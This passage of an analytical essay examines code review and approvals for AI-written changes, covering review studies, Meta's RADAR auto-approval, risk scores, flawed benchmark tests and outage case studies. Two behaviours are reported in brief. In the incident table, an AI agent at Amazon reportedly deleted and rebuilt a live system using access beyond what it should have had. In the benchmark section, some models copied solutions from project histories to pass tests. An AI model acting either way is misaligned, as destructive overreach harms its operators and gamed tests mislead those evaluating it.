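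*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Projects may have merged agents' work without human review while it was new, then applied their normal rules.

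The developer who requested the code was the only person who examined it in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is more common for agents' work than for human work if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if the developer counts as the author.

A developer who asks an AI to write a change is better placed to catch faults than an author, but worse placed than an independent reviewer. The engineer who asked Copilot to fix the theatre's booking fee did not write the code, so he may notice a slip in it. But if he misunderstood how the fee should work, the agent followed his misunderstanding, and he will see nothing wrong. GitHub's rule that his approval does not count toward the required approvals therefore makes sense even when he has read every line.

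### Less stable delivery, but fewer reverts

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. DORA measures instability by the change fail rate and the rework rate. DORA's 2024 survey had linked AI use to slower and less stable delivery. Since 95% of the 2025 respondents used AI, the survey mostly compares people who rely on it more with those who rely on it less, and heavy users may differ in other ways. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

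DORA published a further report in May 2026, on the return on investment from AI. According to the podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), DORA warns that AI multiplies the problems of organisations with weak engineering practices, and describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output rises. This neither confirms nor overturns the earlier finding on stability, because a dip in productivity is different from a rise in failures.

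Google's records of individual changes seem at first to contradict the survey. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written C++ changes. The AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking threads (objections the author must resolve before merging) and failed to build about 1.3 times as often. Yet engineers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often.

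These ratios don't adjust for size, and the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written ones. Reviewers would probably have raised more objections to human-written changes of that length too, so the number of blocking threads doesn't show that AI writes worse code line for line.

Tran and colleagues think that automated checks and reviewers catch the serious errors before or immediately after release. Suppose 5 in 100 human-written changes are faulty and these safeguards catch 60% of them, so 2 escape. If 8 in 100 AI-generated changes are faulty and the same share is caught, 3.2 escape. For only 1.8 to escape, which is 0.9 times the human figure, the safeguards would have to catch about 78% of the faulty AI-generated changes. That could happen at Google if reviewers look harder at AI-generated code or if automated checks find its faults more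 easily. At a company whose tired reviewers and limited tests catch only 40%, 4.8 would escape. An industry-wide survey would then find less stable delivery even though Google's data showed fewer reverts.

The two measures also cover different events, because DORA's measures include failures that a team repairs, whereas Google's figure counts only reverts. If an agent can write a repair in ten minutes, engineers may repair a faulty change they would once have reverted. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults. Soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a large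 rise in new faults.

The number of failures can also rise while the revert rate stays flat. By the same estimates, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 because each developer was making more changes. Some problems never lead to a revert. At Google, relative to each group's starting level, functions written mostly by AI grew to use about 5% more computing power and 8% more memory than human-written ones. The company pays for this extra usage even if customers never notice it.

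Part of the instability in the 2025 survey may have been temporary. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service for building and testing code, analysed 28 million automated runs from September 2025. On main branches, which hold the shared version of a team's code, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest rate in five years according to Thoughtworks, which sponsored the report. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's own newsletter, reports that by August 2026 the success rate had recovered and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. A failed run often means that a test caught a fault in time, but the recovery still suggests that teams can adapt. The newsletter also reports that unfinished work is piling up, because reviewing and combining changes has not become nearly as easy as starting them.

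### How reviewers decide what deserves their time

Reviewers with too much to read have to choose what to check closely. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Most respondents said they had more to review since such requests became common. The researchers also asked how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. This table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

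| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for reorganised code. A reviewer has to trust the author's claim that nothing else changed, and tests may not cover every behaviour that could have changed. The gap is small for security-sensitive code because hardly anyone would accept it unexplained from a human either. The survey probably exaggerates the gaps, since the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds.

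Many reviewers also set conditions before they begin. Two-thirds wanted an AI-written change to pass its tests first, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague, generic description (65%). About half each chose very large, undivided changes and missing tests.

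This is a sensible way to ration attention, but an agent can easily meet some of the conditions. It can write a clear description of a wrong change and supply tests that the change passes. A named person who can answer questions about the code is harder to fake, and some open-source projects now require one. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, which found that 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects had AI policies and that 74% of those policies required human involvement.

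### Plausible code and habitual approval

AI-written code is often tidy and well described, and it often comes with passing tests. These used to be signs that the author had taken care, so a reviewer who still reads them that way may approve too quickly. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents now runs AI-written changes locally because they often look right and pass the tests but fail in unusual cases. Another used to skim new tests but now reads them closely, having found that some check nothing important. Of the 200 respondents who described a change in their habits, 62.5% mentioned this kind of active checking.

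Records of what reviewers do are less reassuring. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time and found that they came to approve more of the agents' work and comment on it less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. When people wrote changes without AI, projects approved core members' work faster.

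Neither finding proves that reviewers became careless. Agents improved over the period, so approving more of their work could have been reasonable, and occasional contributors may have used AI mainly for small, safe tasks. A researcher would need to know how many of the approved changes were faulty to distinguish justified trust from habit.

The same problem arises when an agent asks permission to act, for example before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. As with the FCA's figure for approval boards, the rate alone doesn't show whether the refusals stopped anything harmful.

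Frequent requests get people into the habit of approving. If 990 in 1,000 are harmless, a user can approve without reading for weeks before anything goes wrong. An organisation could test how carefully its staff read requests by planting a few that they ought to refuse, in a test environment where approving them does no damage. It could also ask for permission only for actions that are hard to undo.

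### When one model writes, tests and reviews

AI review is an obvious option when reviewers are scarce, because AI tools can read every change and don't get tired. But if the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, the same misunderstanding may appear in all three.

Suppose the theatre's manager asks for a new rule: "Refund the booking fee if the customer cancels within 24 hours." She means within 24 hours of buying the ticket, but the agent interprets it as within 24 hours of the performance and writes code that refunds last-minute cancellations. Its test cancels a booking three hours before the performance and confirms the refund. When the same model reviews the change, it interprets the rule the same way, finds that the code and test match that interpretation, and approves.

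The wording causes the misreading, so a fourth review by the same model would hardly help. A box-office clerk who knows the refund policy could spot the mistake by reading one line of the test.

A model from another company might read the sentence differently, but models share more mistakes than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

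*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If this carries over to code, an AI reviewer may be too lenient with an AI author that resembles it.

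The 60% figure can't be used directly in the formula for two checks, because choosing the same wrong answer on a test is different from overlooking the same fault in a program. The code-review experiments described earlier are more relevant. Adding a different model clearly helped in one and made little difference in the other. AI review can catch faults, but neither result supports treating an AI approval as proof that a change is sound.

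At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread to 84% of pull requests while human review shrank, and the revert rate didn't rise. This is indirect evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show how many faults the AI reviewers found, because the company changed its coding tools, review process and volume of work at the same time, and the study had no data on incidents.

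AI reviewers also give people more to read. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company. Useful comments save human reviewers time, but checking false alarms takes up some of the attention the bots were supposed to free.

### What one more human sign-off is worth

Requiring another sign-off doesn't add reviewing hours. Suppose AI doubles the output of the invented company from earlier to 2,000 changes a year, of which 100 are faulty. As before, half of the faults are visible slips and half are timing errors. A reviewer with enough time would let 40 through. But the company's reviewing hours haven't increased, so each change gets half the reviewing time. If a hurried reviewer misses 25% of the slips and 85% of the timing errors, 55 faults get through.

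The company now requires a second reviewer for every change but doesn't hire anyone, so the time for each reading halves again. The miss rates might rise to 40% and 95%. About 53 faults would then escape, so the new rule would prevent only two. If the company instead paid for enough extra hours to give each of the two reviewers as much time per change as the single reviewer had, about 39 would escape. If it used the same hours to give one reviewer enough time, 40 would escape. The miss rates are invented, but a company can estimate its own by planting faults and varying how much time reviewers have.

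An extra sign-off catches more faults on a change that no person has read. With enough time, the first reviewer at the invented company catches 60% of faults, and a second similar reviewer catches a further 15%. An hour spent reviewing an unread change therefore prevents four times as many faults as an hour spent on a second review, if both changes are equally likely to be faulty. At the company in He and colleagues' study, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, so a manager with a few spare hours for reviewing might do best to start with those.

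Human review adds less when AI review has already caught the problems a person would find. The person can add more by starting from different information, such as the refund policy or the original customer complaint, than by rereading the code for slips. This also makes it easier to notice when the code, the tests and the AI review are all based on a misreading of the request.

The advantage also depends on which changes go unread. If the company lets only its safest changes skip human review, and these are less than a quarter as likely to contain a fault as the others, the hour is better spent on a second reading of the riskier ones. A company can check this by having someone carefully read equal random samples of changes that skipped review and changes that didn't, then comparing how many faults they find in each.

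## What can automated verification do in place of an approval?

Automated verification can replace an approval whose only purpose is to find faults, if the change is low-risk and easy to undo. It can't deter fraud or accept a risk on the company's behalf, and it misses faults that nobody thought to check for. Meta now lets software approve hundreds of thousands of changes that once needed a human reviewer. Those changes rarely cause incidents, probably mostly because Meta selects changes that would seldom cause one anyway.

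### What each method can find

Each of these checks would help the theatre with some faults and miss others that a person might notice.

| Method | What a pass shows | Fault it catches that a reader tends to miss | Fault it misses that a reader may catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the specification | The code gave the required answer in the cases the tester chose | A refund refused at exactly 24 hours | Code that also stores card numbers, which no test looks for |
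| Randomised property tests | A general rule held for every input the computer generated | A second fee after an odd sequence of vouchers and reloads | A single fee of the wrong amount on every order |
| Static analysis | A tool that reads code without running it found none of the error patterns it knows | A database connection left open after a rare error | Ordinary-looking code that refunds the wrong customer |
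| Formal proof | The code meets its written specification for every input, if the proof's assumptions hold | A total too large for the computer to store | A specification that ignores the touring company's contract |
| Staged rollout with automatic revert | The chosen measurements stayed normal for the first users | A page that fails on an old phone no tester owned | A small overcharge that no measurement tracks |

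A specification is a written statement of what the code should do. Tests based on it are more useful than tests based on the code, because a tester who starts from the code may only confirm what it already does. Chin (2021), in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!*, generated tests automatically from specifications in Whiley, a programming language designed for formal proof. The tests were effective in many cases and found bugs in Whiley's standard library. A failed test also provides an input that breaks the code, whereas a failed attempt at a proof may only mean that the tool wasn't powerful enough.

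For a property test, the theatre might state that no order ever carries two booking fees, then have a computer try thousands of random sequences of actions to look for one that breaks this rule. In *PropGen* (2026), tests of this kind found 25 previously unknown bugs in mobile apps. In one note-taking app, a photo failed to appear in a note if the user had opened the audio recorder first. A reviewer reading only the photo code could easily have missed this.

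AI agents can write such tests too. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reported 180 bugs in ten software targets. Developers confirmed 109, of which 44 were already known, and rejected three. The rest were still pending. An AI agent had already filtered out false positives, so the tests probably raised many more false alarms than the three rejections suggest. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) warns its agent about one common cause of false alarms, testing a mathematical rule that the code was never meant to follow.

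Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. Most of the others would probably let the program continue with a wrong result, so a staged rollout that monitored only for crashes would miss them. It is therefore useful to combine property tests with staged rollouts.

Static analysis is easy to run on every change because it needs no test cases. A formal proof takes much more work because someone has to state precisely what the code should do and often has to guide the proof. It therefore suits small pieces of code whose failure would cause serious damage.

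A staged rollout lets some faults escape but limits how many users they reach. Meta sometimes accepts preparation for a rollback in place of an approval. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* describes a warning that appears on the riskiest changes. The change's author can clear it by getting a recommended reviewer's approval or by adding a way to switch the new code off safely.

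### From code freezes to risk scores

A code freeze is a blunt way to avoid harmful changes because it blocks nearly all changes for a period. Amazon's Prime Video uses freezes during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of Prime Video's production changes lead to a formally recorded incident, so a freeze holds up about 19 harmless changes for every harmful one.

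Researchers trained a statistical model to pick out harmful code changes. On past changes, it found 79% of those that had caused incidents, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Code complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed. When asked directly which changes were risky, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly as many (78%), but only 16% of its warnings were correct. The researchers intend the model to send risky changes to a person, but they tested it only on past data, so the results don't show how many incidents it would prevent.

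Meta has used risk models during real code freezes. Before that, it asked experts to name the riskiest parts of the code. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) calculated that the experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of past changes, including 38% of those that caused outages. A risk model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8% of those that caused outages.

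In the winter of 2023, Meta's model held back only 16% of changes, and engineers released over a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. This compares only two winters, and other improvements may explain part of the drop. Holding back a faulty change may also just postpone its outage until January, although that still helps when few engineers are on duty. For a partner event in 2024, Meta (2025) reports releasing more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, "with minimal production impact", but does not give the number of incidents.

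In the model, changes with more reviewers were also more likely to cause outages. Mockus and colleagues attribute this to engineers asking for more scrutiny when they sense that a change is risky. Meta didn't want a model that seemed to discourage review, so it chose predictors that encouraged sensible precautions.

### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta (2022) said that every change must be reviewed "without exception". Its RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues built to relieve overloaded reviewers, now makes a large exception. An AI-written change typically goes through these steps:

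1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. Many AI-written changes come from a runbook, a standing set of instructions for one kind of task. The runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and had few reverts or rejections. Code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, open-source code and changes that need additional reviews go to people.
2. A risk score ranks the change by its predicted chance of causing an incident. It must be among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved runbook with a good record.
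3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting, logging or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security weakness sends the change to a person.
4. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, must also pass. Automated builds and tests are the most familiar kind.
5. The change waits for a set period before it lands, which is Meta's term for merging. A person can still reject it during that time.

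The rules for human-written changes are stricter in some ways. By default, the change must be among the safest 5%, and the author must have a suitable role and be part of an on-call rotation. If the change passes, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR waives the later review if the change meets stricter criteria.

One organisation within Meta relaxed its risk threshold for AI-written changes so much that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead. Simple rewriting tools that follow fixed rules and use no AI can get one approval for all their changes. This is reasonable if the rule is sound, because reading the same substitution a thousand times would add little.

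Keeping people involved in code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley preserves the deterrent to fraud. Meta also limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which caps the damage if one starts producing bad code. Fewer human reviews may still have a drawback that incident counts don't measure, since colleagues learn about the code by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable for now but say this could change as RADAR expands.

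### How much of RADAR's record is selection?

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. But Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR rather than assigning them at random, so these rates would be lower even if RADAR's checks found no faults.

Earlier data on the risk score indicates roughly how much selection could explain. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that the riskiest half of changes contained 84.6% to 88.5% of those that caused outages, depending on the model. The safest half contained the other 11.5% to 15.4%, so its outage rate was already 5 to 8 times lower.

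The current score may separate risky changes from safe ones better than the older models did. Adams and colleagues give the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes in the riskiest 10% of changes, while the older models caught 27.9% to 42.3%. If the safest half's share of incidents fell in proportion to the share missed, from 11.5% to 8%, its incident rate would be about one-twelfth of the other half's.

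That leaves a further factor of roughly four to explain. Many RADAR changes had to meet a stricter threshold than the safest half, and the AI reviewer favours kinds of change that are very unlikely to cause an outage, such as edits to comments. However, the comparison group also includes some low-risk changes, which would narrow the expected gap. Selection could plausibly explain most or all of the difference, but we can't tell from the published data.

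The much smaller gap in reverts also suggests selection. The score predicts incidents, and RADAR's changes differ from the others most in incidents. If RADAR were mainly finding faults of every kind, we might expect a larger gap in reverts too, though engineers also revert changes for reasons unrelated to faults.

The paper calculates the incident and revert rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If the paper counted incidents only from the changes that landed, the incident rate per landed change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half that for other changes.

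Adams and colleagues also say that relaxing the main risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did not make RADAR less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but they don't give the earlier approval rate. The incident and revert rates cover the whole period, so they don't show whether changes became riskier after the threshold moved.

The paper's claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be literally true, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%. The reported 35% fall in review time is possible, but simple changes would probably have moved faster than average anyway.

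Still, RADAR can be useful even if it is no better than a human reviewer. About two in a thousand of Meta's changes cause outages, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). One-fiftieth of that rate would mean about 13 incidents among the 331,720 landed changes. Even if human reviewers could have prevented all 13, they would have had to read about 25,000 changes for each incident prevented. At ten minutes per change, that is more than two years of one person's work. In the older data, the riskiest 5% of changes included about one outage for every 110 to 160 changes, so reviewers' time would be much more useful there.

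A footnote in the RADAR paper seems to say that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more relevant than the ratios, but the experts presumably worked for Meta and knew what the study was evaluating.

A randomised trial could send some of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers as well. But incidents are so rare that detecting a halving of their rate would take about 1.2 million changes in each group. Having people carefully read a random 2,000 approved changes and count the real faults would take far less work. If they found none, the share of approved changes with a fault they could detect would probably be below 0.15%.

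### Extra review for the riskiest changes

In a randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues took 15,794 changes that the score ranked among the riskiest 5% and recommended an extra reviewer for about half of them. Developers who tried to land one of the changes in this group without resolving the risk also saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

Changes in this group received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned them 13% more often. The share whose final risk score fell below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%. Processing took only 0.45% longer. So an extra review of a risky change can add little delay, at least in a system that finds a suitable reviewer automatically.

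The trial's listed measures did not include outages, so it doesn't show whether the extra reviewer made the changes safer. A lower risk score is weak evidence of safety because the score also depends on the author's description and test plan, so an author might lower it by writing a better test plan without improving the code. The trial also combined the extra reviewer with the warning, so it can't separate their effects.

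Yet the trial may have been large enough to answer the more important question of whether outages fell. If the older outage rates apply, each group would normally have had 50 to 70 outages. Counting them would have given Meta a good chance of detecting a halving, but not a modest reduction. Few organisations could run such a trial, so the outage counts would be valuable if Meta published them.

Risk scores can also show reviewers where to look. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of code that received most of the model's attention. In 54% of cases, these blocks covered the lines that caused the outage, and on average they made up 26% of the changed lines. The highlighted blocks are a useful place to start, but a reviewer who read nothing else would often miss the cause.

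### When the tests are wrong

Automated checks are only as good as the tests behind them. AI developers compare models using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 coding problems from real open-source projects. A model's answer counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the collection.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Just over a third had tests that required unnecessary details. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from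 the description.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole collection. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed, despite the three expert reviews.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

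Overly strict tests waste time by rejecting good code, but lenient tests are worse for safety because they let faults through. The engineers identified poor test coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted check. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, lenient tests were the most common flaw. OpenAI's audit of the older collection was unlikely to find many lenient tests because it began with problems that a model had failed, and lenient tests let wrong answers pass. A company that examines its tests only when they fail is likely to miss lenient tests for the same reason. Planting faults is a way to check tests as well as reviewers.

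A model can also pass tests without solving the problem itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These figures don't measure what share of an ordinary company's tests are wrong. Many of the strict tests did little harm in the original projects, where the same person often wrote both the code and the test and knew which function name to use. The lenient tests are more worrying, because they could have let faults through in those projects too.

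### Faults and harms that checks don't cover

A check can be accurate and still enforce the wrong rule. The agent misread the theatre's 24-hour refund rule, and a formal proof based on that misreading would have confirmed that the code always followed the misread rule, even though it refunded the wrong customers. The box-office clerk would help most by reading the specification before anyone writes the code.

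Tests can also miss faults that appear only under rare conditions. A program as reliable as the average one in Knight and Leveson's experiment would have an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests despite its faults. Test writers may also leave out unusual inputs on purpose to avoid false alarms. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) tells its AI agent to prefer tests that use only valid inputs over tests that cover every valid input, because "90% is good enough". This is sensible if false alarms cause a lot of trouble, but the remaining 10% may well include the inputs that trigger a rare fault.

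Staged rollouts have the same problem at small organisations. Suppose the theatre takes 500 orders a day and sends a tenth of them to the new version. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing on the first day. The theatre would need to wait about 60 days for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At a site with a million orders a day, the fault could appear within minutes, so a short staged rollout provides much stronger evidence at Meta than at the theatre.

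Automated checks also need maintenance. If the theatre changes its refund policy, someone has to update the tests and decide whether each failure comes from a new fault or an outdated test. AI can write tests with little effort, but a person still has to decide what the policy should be. The tools around the tests need maintenance too. Kurup and colleagues first wrote separate scripts to measure code in each programming language, but the scripts broke too easily, so the team switched to an AI model that gave similar but not identical measurements. Abreu and colleagues warn that risk models may become less accurate over time and need retraining.

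Finally, reverting a change doesn't always undo its harm. The theatre can refund a duplicate booking fee, but it can't take back card numbers that its website has published. A staged rollout to a tenth of customers would still expose those customers' details. When a change could cause irreversible harm, the evidence that it is safe has to come before the first release, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is strong enough.

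A risk score like Meta's doesn't fully address this, because it estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, not how much permanent damage the incident would do. A company that copied RADAR could also require a person to review any change that can delete data, send money or expose personal records, however low its score.

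## Would another approval have stopped the known failures?

Another approver could probably have stopped Knight Capital's failure in 2012 and perhaps one of Amazon's, but probably not CrowdStrike's in 2024 or Anthropic's in 2026. For each failure, we can ask what changed, which checks the change passed, what information was missing, and whether another approver would have had it. The last answer is partly a guess, because nobody can repeat the release with another approver.

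| Case | What changed | Checks before release | Missing fact | Would another approver have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New trading code on eight servers | No second check of the copying | One server still had the old code | Yes, by looking at the servers |
| Swedbank, 2022 | Settings in a central banking system | Staff bypassed the formal ones | The settings contained an error | Only if staff had asked, and the approver had read the settings |
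| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A data file for security software | A validator, plus earlier tests and releases of similar files | The software supplied 20 values where the file needed 21 | Probably not from reading the file |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An AI agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system | Reportedly no second approval | The agent had more access than it should have had | Probably, if the agent had needed permission for the deletion |
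| Anthropic, March 2026 | The deletion of an AI agent's old reasoning | Several human and automated reviews, tests and use by staff | The deletion repeated at every turn | Unlikely without code from other parts of the product |
| Amazon, March 2026 | An engineer acted on an AI agent's advice | Unknown | The advice came from an outdated wiki | Only if the approver knew the system well |

### One server out of eight

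Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing system mistakenly bought and sold huge numbers of shares, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

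Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. The code replaced Power Peg, a function unused since 2003, and reused the flag that had once activated it. From July 27, Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server. Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades.

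Anyone who compared the eight servers could have seen that one still had the old code. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check, and none did. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event, which is the strongest support for a second person in any of these cases. But that person would have had to check the servers after the code was copied. A manager who approved the release beforehand would have seen code that later worked correctly on the other seven servers. A short program that compared the files on all eight servers after every release could have made the same check as a second technician.

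Copying the code in stages gave no warning either, because the trading programme that used it did not begin until August 1.

Knight also had higher-level approvals. In March 2012, its chief executive signed an annual certification of the firm's risk controls after receiving a report certified by eight senior employees. The reviews behind the report had never covered a possible malfunction of the order router, so a ninth employee's signature would not have added that information.

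Knight also had evidence of the problem before the market opened at 9:30 that day. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. An automatic limit could have reduced the damage whatever the cause. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. If the loss grew steadily, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so stopping the orders after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. While the orders continued, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

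Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It responded by adding an item to a checklist and restricting the system involved, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A new sign-off can have the same weakness if it covers only the kind of change that failed last time.

### A change that bypassed the approval board

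The Swedish bank Swedbank already required approval for the kind of change that caused its 2022 IT failure, but staff went ahead without it. According to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by the financial regulator Finansinspektionen, staff changed the settings of one of the bank's most critical systems on April 28, 2022, to comply with new EU sanctions. Because of a mistake in the new settings, almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, and about 160,000 could not make payments. The regulator fined the bank 850 million kronor.

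Staff were making the change outside the normal service window, so the bank's change advisory board should have assessed it. Staff also skipped the formal request, the risk assessment and the recovery plan. None of the bank's controls caught the deviation. An extra approver within the same process would not have helped, because staff did not use the process.

It is less clear what the board would have done if staff had asked. Its job was to consider the timing, the possible effects on services such as mobile banking, and the precautions. It could have done all of this without reading the settings.

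The rest of the process might have been more useful. The outside supplier that developed the system had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change, and the bank did not tell it the change was going ahead. A risk assessment might have prompted someone to call the supplier. Repairs also caused new problems, including delays to 2.1 million payments, and the bank did not consider all the technical errors resolved until May 4. Swedbank said that skipping the procedures had probably slowed its analysis and increased the damage.

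High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion than the outage supports. Staff didn't use the bank's approvals, so the outage can't show that they were ineffective. It does support the article's narrower argument that a company also needs to detect changes that bypass its approvals. The author works for Kosli, which sells software for tracking changes. Swedbank began building a function into its system to enforce the process and made annual training on the process mandatory. Enforcement would probably do more to prevent a similar outage than adding another approver.

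### Checks that missed the same mismatch

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent data files that describe new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which specified 21 input values for one type of attack pattern, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read the missing value. One pattern in the July file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

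The file had passed an automated validator. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier patterns that had worked. But those patterns had wildcards in the 21st place, as did the patterns in the automated tests. The validator checked new files against the definition file, on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values. None of these checks ran the software with a specific value in the 21st place, so they all missed the same fault and gave much less assurance than the same number of independent checks would have.

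An approver reading the new file would have seen that it used 21 values, the number the definition required. To find the mismatch, they would have had to compare the definition with the software's own code. Loading the file onto a Windows computer would have been simpler, because the software would have crashed as soon as it applied the new pattern.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent these data files to customers quickly so that Falcon could respond to new attacks. If 1% of the affected computers had received the faulty file first and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

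Staged release delays protection against new attacks, as an approval step would. But an hour of staged release also produces evidence from real computers, which an hour spent waiting for a signature may not. CrowdStrike's remedies included an automatic comparison of the two numbers, tests with a specific value in every field, and staged release. It also hired two outside firms to review its code, but it did not list a manager's sign-off on each file among its remedies.

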